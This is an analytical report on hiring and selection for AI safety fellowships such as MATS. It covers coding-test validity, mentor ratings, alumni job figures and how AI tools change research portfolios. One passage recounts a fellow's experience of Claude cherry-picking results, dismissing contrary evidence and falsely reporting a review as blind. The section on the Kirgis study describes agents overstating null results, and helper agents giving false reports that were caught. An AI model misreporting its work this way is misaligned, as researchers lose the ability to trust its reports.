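Employers that MATS interviewed in late 2025 had seen AI coding tools help experienced engineers more than beginners. MATS reports that experienced engineers notice when generated code is badly designed and tell the model how to fix it, while juniors often accept it and build "spaghetti code" that somebody has to rewrite. The organisations expected that within two to five years they would need fewer juniors to carry out technical work, and more people with research taste, strategic judgement and the ability to direct AI systems.

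These are impressions from interviewees who were mostly senior themselves, and nobody measured the difference. But Hume describes a similar change on his team, whose engineers now spend their time on difficult debugging, system design, checking that systems work correctly and simplifying Claude's code. He finds these skills hard to test objectively in a short time.

Marek has written payroll software for years and can probably tell when generated code will cause trouble later. He has much less research experience, so he might accept a bad experiment from a model as readily as a junior engineer accepts bad code.

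A MATS fellow who attended from January to March 2026 described how AI-assisted experiments go wrong. Claude quickly wrote working code, but it also cherry-picked results, dismissed contrary evidence as noise and missed fairly simple flaws in the set-up. The fellow often asked it to arrange a blind review, in which a second copy of the model had to guess what behaviour a dataset showed. Claude frequently put the name of the behaviour in the file name, then reported that the review had been blind. When it had to read many answers, it often checked fewer than a tenth of them. The fellow tried supervising four experiments at once, found critical flaws in all of them, and went back to two. This is one person's experience with two versions of Claude, but a candidate could easily check their own project for the same mistakes.

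### Agents that could engineer but not do the research

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tested what happens when a researcher hands a whole project to an AI agent. They took the main question from each of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, and gave it to an agent running Claude Opus 4.8. Each agent had six days, $3,000 to spend on the model and access to graphics processors. Researchers who wrote the original papers then reviewed the agents' papers as if for a conference.

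The agents did almost all of the engineering without help. They repaired failing machines, ran hundreds of experiments and wrote a script to reproduce every result. Nine of the 11 colleagues who made a prediction about this beforehand expected the agents to get stuck on errors. If experts underestimated the agents this much, some hiring managers probably still give too much credit for code that runs.

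The reviewers rejected both papers, giving them 2 and 1 out of 6. They thought the agents' first ideas were reasonable and similar to their own early approaches. But the agents then tested these ideas on small, hand-picked or artificial datasets, dropped the most ambitious ones within ten hours, and presented weak null results as findings. One agent tried a few ways of using a model's internal signals to detect that its data had changed. When these failed, the agent concluded that no such method would work, which reviewer Viet Nguyen called "a huge leap".

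Other AI systems reviewed the drafts and pointed out many of the same faults. The agents responded by narrowing their claims and adding caveats, but they needed to redesign the experiments. They finished with more than half of their model budget unspent.

Unlike the MATS fellow, Kirgis and colleagues found no sign that the agents had hidden or misrepresented results in the finished papers. They had told the main agent to double-check its helpers' work, and it caught five false or misleading reports. So an agent can report a null result honestly, with plenty of caveats, even when it has no good evidence for the result. A candidate's caveats are now weaker evidence of judgement, unless they come with something like Marek's calculation of how large an effect he could have missed.

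The study covered only two questions, and the reviewers knew that AI had written the papers. The core team disclosed that some of its members are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself rapidly. A repeat of one project with GPT-5.6 Sol failed in similar ways, although that agent found a more realistic dataset. The team plans to try newer models, including Claude Opus 5, which may do better.

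### What Marek's portfolio can still show

None of these employers or mentors has compared AI-assisted portfolios with their owners' later performance, so the value of each part of a portfolio can only be inferred. Working code, a tidy repository and fluent prose have probably lost the most value, because a model can produce all three.

Marek's choice of question should keep more of its value, but the evidence for this is thin. Kirgis and colleagues gave their agents the questions, so their study didn't test how well a model would choose one. It does suggest that a model can easily produce a plausible first hypothesis. How Marek responded when his first explanation failed is better evidence of his skill, since the agents were worst at that.

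Marek's checks are more convincing if they are specific. Suppose he asks an agent to repeat the numbered-lines experiment on another model. The agent writes 20 questions, finds no difference and concludes that numbering doesn't matter. Marek reads the questions, sees that each one reveals that the file is missing, and replaces them with 400 from real user requests. The effect returns. If he publishes both versions and his reason for rejecting the first, readers can judge his decision.

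A *record of decisions* is useful for the same reason, though a long log proves little, because the agents in the study kept research logs too and anyone can alter the dates in a commit history. A few decisions with checkable reasons are worth more than hundreds of routine entries. He could also add a line such as "Claude wrote the scripts, and I read 200 of the answers myself". Some readers might think less of the project for it, but nobody has measured how employers react.

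Defending the work in conversation is the hardest part to hand to a model. The Decoder's *Anthropic bans AI tools during job interviews* describes up to five rounds of interviews and tests, with no AI in the live interviews unless the company permits it. Someone who won a place in OpenAI's MATS stream for autumn 2026 recalled being unprepared when the interviewer brought up an answer from the written application. Marek can expect questions about any part of his project, including the parts Claude wrote. He might be asked why he used 400 prompts or what result would have changed his mind.

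A candidate can rehearse for interviews with Claude, which Anthropic encourages, but he can't rehearse every follow-up question. Interviews come late in the hiring process, though, and the people who screen applications see only text. If AI makes most of that text look competent, they may rely even more on work tests and references.

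## What happened to those selected: performance and jobs

Mentors at MATS rate their fellows on four things: skill in their field, research execution, knowledge of AI safety and commitment to its aims. Comparing these ratings with the fellows' applications shows whether the people with the strongest applications went on to do the best work. The comparison covers three cohorts, from early 2025, summer 2025 and early 2026.

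### A coding test that predicted admission but not ratings

Applicants to all three cohorts took the same timed programming test on CodeSignal, a commercial testing platform. MATS's *C1 — Does the CodeSignal paradox replicate across cohorts?* compares their scores with whether they were admitted and, for those who were, with mentors' ratings.

| Cohort | Applicants with scores | Passed | AUC for passing | Fellows with scores and ratings | Correlation with ratings |
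|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2025 | 499 | 60 | 0.71 | 57 | −0.11 |
| Summer 2025 | 894 | 72 | 0.70 | 70 | −0.18 |
| Early 2026 | 924 | 117 | 0.78 | 71 | +0.02 |

If you picked one person who passed and one who didn't, the one who passed would have the higher coding score 70 to 78 per cent of the time. This is to be expected, because reviewers probably looked at the scores. The analysis also counts cheats as scoring zero, which makes the test look like a better predictor if reviewers rejected them for cheating.

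Among fellows, the programming test scores had almost no relationship with the ratings. Pooling the three cohorts (198 fellows) gives a correlation of about −0.09 (95 per cent confidence interval about −0.23 to 0.06). Half of the overall rating covers knowledge of AI safety and commitment to its aims, which the test can't measure. But the scores did no better at predicting research execution alone, where the correlation was slightly negative in every cohort.

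MATS concludes that it should drop the test or give it less weight. The evidence for this is weaker than it looks, because mentors rated only the people who got in. Selection can completely hide a real relationship, and in the earlier example of public-work scores it made one look half as strong.

In a hypothetical pool of 16 applicants, each has a different combination of coding and research scores, both whole numbers from 1 to 4. Their performance equals their coding score plus twice their research score. A programme adds the two scores and admits the six applicants whose total is at least 6.

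| Coding score | Average performance, all 16 applicants | Average performance, the six admitted |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | (nobody admitted) |
| 2 | 7 | 10 |
| 3 | 8 | 10 |
| 4 | 9 | 10 |

Across all the applicants, each extra point for coding goes with an extra point of performance, but among the six who got in, performance doesn't visibly vary with coding score. This is because the person with a 2 for coding needed a 4 for research to get in, while people with a 4 for coding could get in with a 2 for research. Someone who studied only these six might drop the coding test. If the programme then chose six people by research score alone, breaking ties at random, average performance would fall from 10 to about 9.8.

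Something like this probably happened at MATS, to an unknown degree. In 2026, 87 applicants took a five-hour engineering task set by Anthropic and OpenAI's joint stream. MATS reports that their scores on the task had a correlation of only 0.15 with their scores on that year's version of the CodeSignal test, with a margin of error that included zero. Scores on two programming tests would normally correlate more strongly in a group with a wide range of ability, so these applicants were probably too similar for the tests to separate them reliably.

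The result is therefore mildly reassuring for an applicant who codes well enough to get in but not brilliantly. It isn't reassuring for someone who can barely program, because the data include very few such people.

### Predicting ratings from the whole application

MATS also tried to predict ratings from several parts of the application together, including the coding score, level of education and number of skills at each level of experience. For the two later cohorts, it could add reviewers' marks for research independence, publication record, technical execution and motivation.

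The usual measure of such a prediction is R², the share of the variation in ratings that the prediction accounts for. R² was 0.08 for 57 fellows in early 2025, 0.34 for 67 in summer 2025 and 0.26 for 55 in early 2026. The written summary puts the share at under 25 per cent, which is wrong for the two later cohorts. MATS's overview of all the analyses gives "at most ~25%" and lists the 0.34 just below. The phrase may be left over from an earlier study of the summer 2025 cohort, which found an R² below 0.25.

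But 0.34 is probably too high, because a prediction fitted to a small group will match some of its quirks by chance. From the description, MATS seems to have used nine pieces of information for the later cohorts, and nine columns of random numbers would on average account for about 14 per cent of the variation among 67 people. The standard correction for this, assuming nine pieces of information for the later cohorts and five for the first, gives roughly zero, 0.23 and 0.12. So the true share may well be under 25 per cent, although MATS's own numbers don't show it.

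Even an R² of 0.25 isn't much help in choosing between two people. The typical error in predicting a rating is only about 13 per cent smaller than it would be if you guessed the average for everyone. MATS thinks that applications can at best identify people who are unlikely to succeed, and that ranking applicants within the top fifth is "largely guesswork". Much depends on what happens later, such as whether the fellow gets on with the mentor and whether the project works.

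No single part of the application was a strong predictor in all three cohorts, but MATS says research independence looked meaningful in the two cohorts where reviewers rated it. This is encouraging for self-taught candidates, who can show the independence employers say they want by doing a project alone. But MATS doesn't explain how reviewers judged independence, and they may have rated a doctorate higher than four months of work in the evenings.

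The evidence on publication records is less clear. In its summary of the cross-cohort analyses, MATS says these records consistently helped predict both mentors' ratings and later publications, but that claim doesn't appear in the report on ratings. The summary also gives smaller samples for the first two cohorts (37 and 58 fellows) than the report does, so it may describe a different version of the analysis.

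References from AI safety organisations predicted performance slightly better than the coding test did. According to MATS, the 32 fellows in the early 2026 cohort with a referee from one of these organisations averaged 7.65 out of 10, compared with 7.31 for the other 54. But the 40 fellows with a referee from academic machine learning averaged about half a point less than the rest. This is probably the same effect as in the example of the 16 applicants. Fellows without an academic referee may have needed some other strength to get in, which mentors then noticed.

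### Problems with mentors' ratings

A mentor who likes a fellow may give high marks for everything. MATS's *D5 — Are mentor evaluations measuring one thing or four?* looks for signs of this by checking how closely the four ratings move together. In each of four cohorts, a single underlying factor could account for between 60 and 69 per cent of the variation among the ratings, compared with about 25 per cent if they were unrelated and 100 per cent if they always moved together.

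MATS calls this a halo effect, meaning that a good overall impression raises every mark. Alternatively, capable people who care about AI safety may also tend to know more about it and work harder. Having two mentors rate the same fellow separately would help show which explanation is right. In either case, a fellow's rating for research execution doesn't measure research execution alone.

The ratings have other weaknesses. Mentors judge people they chose themselves, and some rate more generously than others. They also rate fellows on twelve weeks of work, much of which they helped to plan.

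MATS also measures quality by having reviewers grade a research plan that each fellow writes during the programme. MATS's *D6 — Is SRP/FRP a useful program-quality signal?* finds that these grades correlate only weakly with fellows' ratings, at 0.23, 0.11 and 0.06 for the three cohorts, from earliest to latest. The grades were even less useful for predicting who would publish, with correlations between −0.03 and 0.08.

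So fellows who do well on one measure often don't on another. This may be because the measures capture different achievements, since a fellow can plan an excellent experiment and then run it badly during the twelve weeks. But if MATS's own measures of performance agree this poorly, a weak correlation between applications and ratings could be partly due to flaws in the ratings.

### Who went on to publish

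Publications don't depend only on the mentor's opinion. MATS predicted which fellows would publish after the programme with AUCs between 0.72 and 0.78 for four cohorts. For the later cohorts, the reviewers' mark for an applicant's publication record was the strongest single predictor.

These AUCs are very uncertain. MATS tested each prediction on the same people whose data it had used to make the prediction. The summer 2025 figure is based on 21 fellows, 10 of whom had published, and its uncertainty range is 0.56 to 0.97. Those 21 are also unusual because none of them stayed for the funded extension. Of the 96 summer 2025 fellows in the publication records, 75 did stay, and the analysis puts them in a separate group.

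Fellows who stayed on were more likely to have published (47 of 75) than those who left (10 of 21). The extra months probably helped, but MATS and the mentors also chose who could stay. Comparisons between cohorts also need to account for how long each has had to publish. Only 12 or 13 of the 87 fellows from early 2026 had published when MATS counted, a few months after they started.

The link between earlier and later publications doesn't show whether writing a first blog post would make someone like Marek more likely to publish a paper later, or whether persistence leads to both.

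### MATS alumni and jobs

In August 2026, MATS reported that 75 per cent of alumni who graduated before 2026 were working in AI safety or security. It had 631 alumni in total, including people from 2026, but it gives neither the number who graduated earlier nor a response rate. The MATS web page *Advance your career in AI alignment & security* gives the figure as 75 per cent of alumni, without limiting it to those who graduated before 2026.

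MATS put the figure at 80 per cent in an earlier announcement, for those who graduated before 2025. Newer graduates may be finding it harder to get jobs, or they may have had less time to find them. MATS may also have changed how it counts.

According to *Do AI safety talent programmes work*, 46 per cent of alumni answered a survey that MATS published. MATS doesn't say whether the 75 per cent comes from that survey. If it does, the true share of alumni in the field could be anywhere from about 35 per cent, if nobody who ignored the survey was in the field, to about 89 per cent, if all of them were. Neither extreme is likely, but people with good news are probably more willing to answer.

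In *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?*, Chris Clay made an independent check using more than 600 LinkedIn profiles from nine fellowships. He found that the average fellowship kept about as many people in the field as MATS did, and that most of those who stayed worked at nonprofits. He relied partly on AI tools and partly on his own judgement of what counts as AI safety work, and he advises treating the results as a rough guide. His sample also leaves out anyone who didn't list the fellowship on LinkedIn.

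"Working in AI safety" also covers much more than having a job on an alignment team, and can include a doctorate or several months of independent research on a grant. In an older survey by MATS, 54 per cent of respondents said they had applied for a job and got past the first round of interviews. The rest include people who never applied, so this figure isn't a success rate.

In the third quarter of 2025, MATS surveyed alumni about how the program had helped them and received 123 responses. Thirty-two people said it had improved their research or technical skills, 30 cited a stronger résumé, 24 professional connections and 21 a reference from their mentor. According to the summary, connections and résumés were mentioned most and skills less often, but skills came first in the table. The résumé answer is the closest to public work, though listing the fellowship would strengthen a résumé even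 if the fellow had published nothing.

The same analysis reports the share of alumni working at leading AI companies, but those figures are hard to believe. For one group, it puts 100 per cent at such companies and 94 per cent at AI safety organisations. These categories could overlap, but an error in classifying employers is more likely.

### Papers that didn't lead to the planned job

The clearest evidence that public work can be insufficient comes from the winter 2023–24 MATS fellows. MATS reported that over 60 per cent of them still saw their publication record as an obstacle to a career in alignment at the end of the main programme. Thirty-six people then did a four-month extension, which gave them time to finish papers.

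When MATS followed up about five months after the extension ended, around 75 per cent of the 36 fellows had published something, such as a paper, a blog post or code. MATS says in one place that 57 per cent of all the fellows got a paper through peer review, but in another that 57 per cent of those who published did, which would be about 43 per cent of the total.

Most had hoped to join a leading AI company. MATS found no clear case of anyone who planned this and succeeded, although one person joined such a company in a technical job outside safety. Only 18 people answered the later questions about work. Eleven were working full-time on AI safety, but these included independent researchers, who made up a third of all respondents. Three had no paid position.

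The results don't show whether those three had published. With so few answers, a couple more could change the findings. Many fellows were concerned that the companies asked for three to five years of software or machine-learning engineering experience, which suggests why a paper might not have been enough. Their concern matches Anthropic's advertisements, which list research output and professional engineering experience as separate requirements.

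One fellow got a job at a safety organisation and thought it "probably only happened because of MATS". Conditions have changed since 2024, and leading companies have certainly hired from later cohorts. Publishing made these fellows better candidates for research without making them experienced engineers.

### Anthropic's fellows and Nanda's alumni

Anthropic has reported different job figures for its Fellows Program at different times. Early in 2026, it advertised that over 40 per cent of earlier fellows had received a full-time offer. In a later advertisement, it gave a range of 25 to 50 per cent. For the cohort starting in January 2027, it says that over 35 per cent of past fellows joined the company full-time to work on AI safety.

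Some people turn down job offers, so the newest figure is the most useful to applicants. It may not mean that fellows' chances have fallen. Anthropic says that more than 200 people have taken part since early 2025, but doesn't say how many were in the past cohorts it used to calculate the percentage. The programme began as a pilot for 10 to 15 fellows. In a group of 15, one extra offer would have raised the percentage by almost seven points.

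The share of fellows who published has fallen too, from over 80 per cent who produced papers to over 65 per cent who published some work. The later figure covers more fellows, some of whom may not have had time to finish. A fellow is still about twice as likely to publish as to join Anthropic, so there must be many who publish but don't get a job there. Anthropic says it has helped many others into safety work elsewhere.

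In August 2025, Nanda wrote that seven people who had been through his MATS stream were doing interpretability research at leading AI companies, including Conmy, who worked for him. Two more led research teams at AISI. He had mentored about 50 junior researchers over the previous three years, so the seven make up about 14 per cent. Some of the 50 had only just finished, and others had good jobs that this count leaves out.

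Joseph Bloom, one of Nanda's former fellows, now leads AISI's work on model transparency. According to his MATS profile, he maintained TransformerLens, a widely used interpretability library, and wrote another called SAE Lens. This work is an unusually good example of the public engineering that Jones and Zimmerman recommend. But Bloom also had Nanda as a mentor and had done his own research, and the profile doesn't say which of these mattered to AISI.

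### Why job figures can't isolate the value of public work

By the end of a fellowship, most people have worked under a researcher's supervision for months, met people at organisations that might hire them, and probably finished a project. At Anthropic, the employer has also watched them work, so a fellow's public paper may add little to what the mentor already knows.

Comparing fellows who published with those who didn't wouldn't solve the problem. Imagine 80 fellows, half of whom get an enthusiastic reference. Those with the reference have an 80 per cent chance of a job and the others have a 40 per cent chance, whether or not they publish. Thirty of those with the reference publish, but only 10 of those without it. Then 28 of the 40 people who published get jobs, compared with 20 of the 40 who didn't. Publishing seems to raise the chance of a job from 50 to 70 per cent, although in this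 example it has no effect.

Nobody seems to have done a study comparing people with equally strong references. *Do AI safety talent programmes work* reviewed 17 programmes and found that none had published a comparison group or followed up its rejected applicants. Clay had asked for help finding out how many people would have entered the field without a fellowship, but the review found no one who had taken up the request.

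### What applicants say happened

Individual accounts can show how public work helped in a particular case, but not how often it does. One comes from a mathematician who leads language-model research at Timaeus, a small AI safety organisation. He had a doctorate and a couple of years as a software engineer at startups. All his earlier code was private, so he had almost nothing on GitHub. But he had a blog on his personal website, and after he got the job somebody told him that one of his posts had been fairly influential in the decision.

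His experience supports the advice to publish, though he was already well qualified and his employer was small enough that someone apparently read the post. He found the job through an ordinary advertisement on the forum LessWrong. He now tells newcomers to start a small research project instead of studying for three to six months. He suggests matching the project to a particular organisation's interests and emailing the results to that organisation.

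Before MATS centralised its selection process, an applicant to its summer 2024 cohort interviewed with twelve mentors and got offers from five. The mentors were most interested in the applicant's work on a benchmark for unlearning (removing dangerous knowledge from a model) and work at METR on measuring what models can do autonomously. They asked little about the applicant's software engineering or a survey paper on AI deception. The applicant concluded that machine-learning research close to a mentor's own interests mattered much more than other experience.

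This fits the 2026 formula, which gives less value to research in distant areas, and Hobbhahn's advice to do the kind of work one wants to do professionally. But the METR project carried a respected employer's name, so it is hard to know how a similar project by someone working alone would have fared. The applicant also wasn't typical, as they later learned that getting so many interviews and offers was unusual. The process took them 31 hours.

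Accounts of failure are harder to interpret because employers seldom explain rejections. In *Feedback request*, a former data scientist and machine-learning engineer describes applying for alignment jobs for more than three years without success. The writer had contributed to several research projects, and researchers were willing to confirm this. These seem to be two of the things employers ask for, but nobody had told the writer what was missing. The contributions may also have been less visible, or less relevant to the jobs, than the writer thought.

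*Stop applying and get to work* describes how its author spent about seven months of 2025 concentrating on applications and found the repeated rejections discouraging. The post advises people in the same position to find something useful to do and start, provided they can motivate themselves and have enough savings. Many people don't have the savings, and it is unclear whether the work would eventually lead to a job.

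An older post, *I'm leaving AI alignment*, describes what happened when one independent researcher's funding ran out. The researcher had nine months of funding between January 2019 and January 2020. Two funds then rejected applications for more, and the researcher knew of no alignment organisation that would employ someone remotely. The post says that every job requires both results and relationships. Marek's problem is similar, although the field is much larger now.

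These three posts show that contributing to research, even for several years, doesn't guarantee a job. None of them proves that employers ignored good public work, and Hobbhahn thought the employers who rejected him had chosen correctly.

### Comparing the three preferences with the record

The table sets what employers say they want against the evidence on who got in, how they performed and where they found work.

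| Stated preference | Getting chosen | Later ratings | Finding a job |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research taste | Supported | Some support | Untested |
| Honest reporting of negative results | Untested | Untested | Untested |
| Engineering skill | Supported | No relationship for the coding test, among those admitted | Untested |

**Research taste** has the best support. In 2026, mentors were more likely to rank applicants who did well on the taste test, although some of the mentors had probably seen the results. In the earlier cohorts, reviewers' marks for research independence seemed to help predict ratings. However, independence is only one part of taste, since someone can work independently on a dull question.

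The evidence on engineering skill appears to contradict employers, but only if a CodeSignal score measures that skill fairly. The test rewards fast programming, which is different from the deep engineering skill that Nanda's team at Google DeepMind wants. A twelve-week fellowship may not require much of that deeper skill either, so an engineer could be only an average fellow and still be the person a company needs. Comparing the job performance of hires with different engineering records would be more useful, but the companies haven't published any such comparison.

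No part of MATS's selection score covers **honest reporting**, and mentors don't rate it separately. It might affect the rating for research execution, but possibly by lowering it. A fellow who exaggerates a result could look more successful than one who reports a null result, and the mentor may not discover the exaggeration until someone tries to repeat the experiment, long after the twelve weeks are over.
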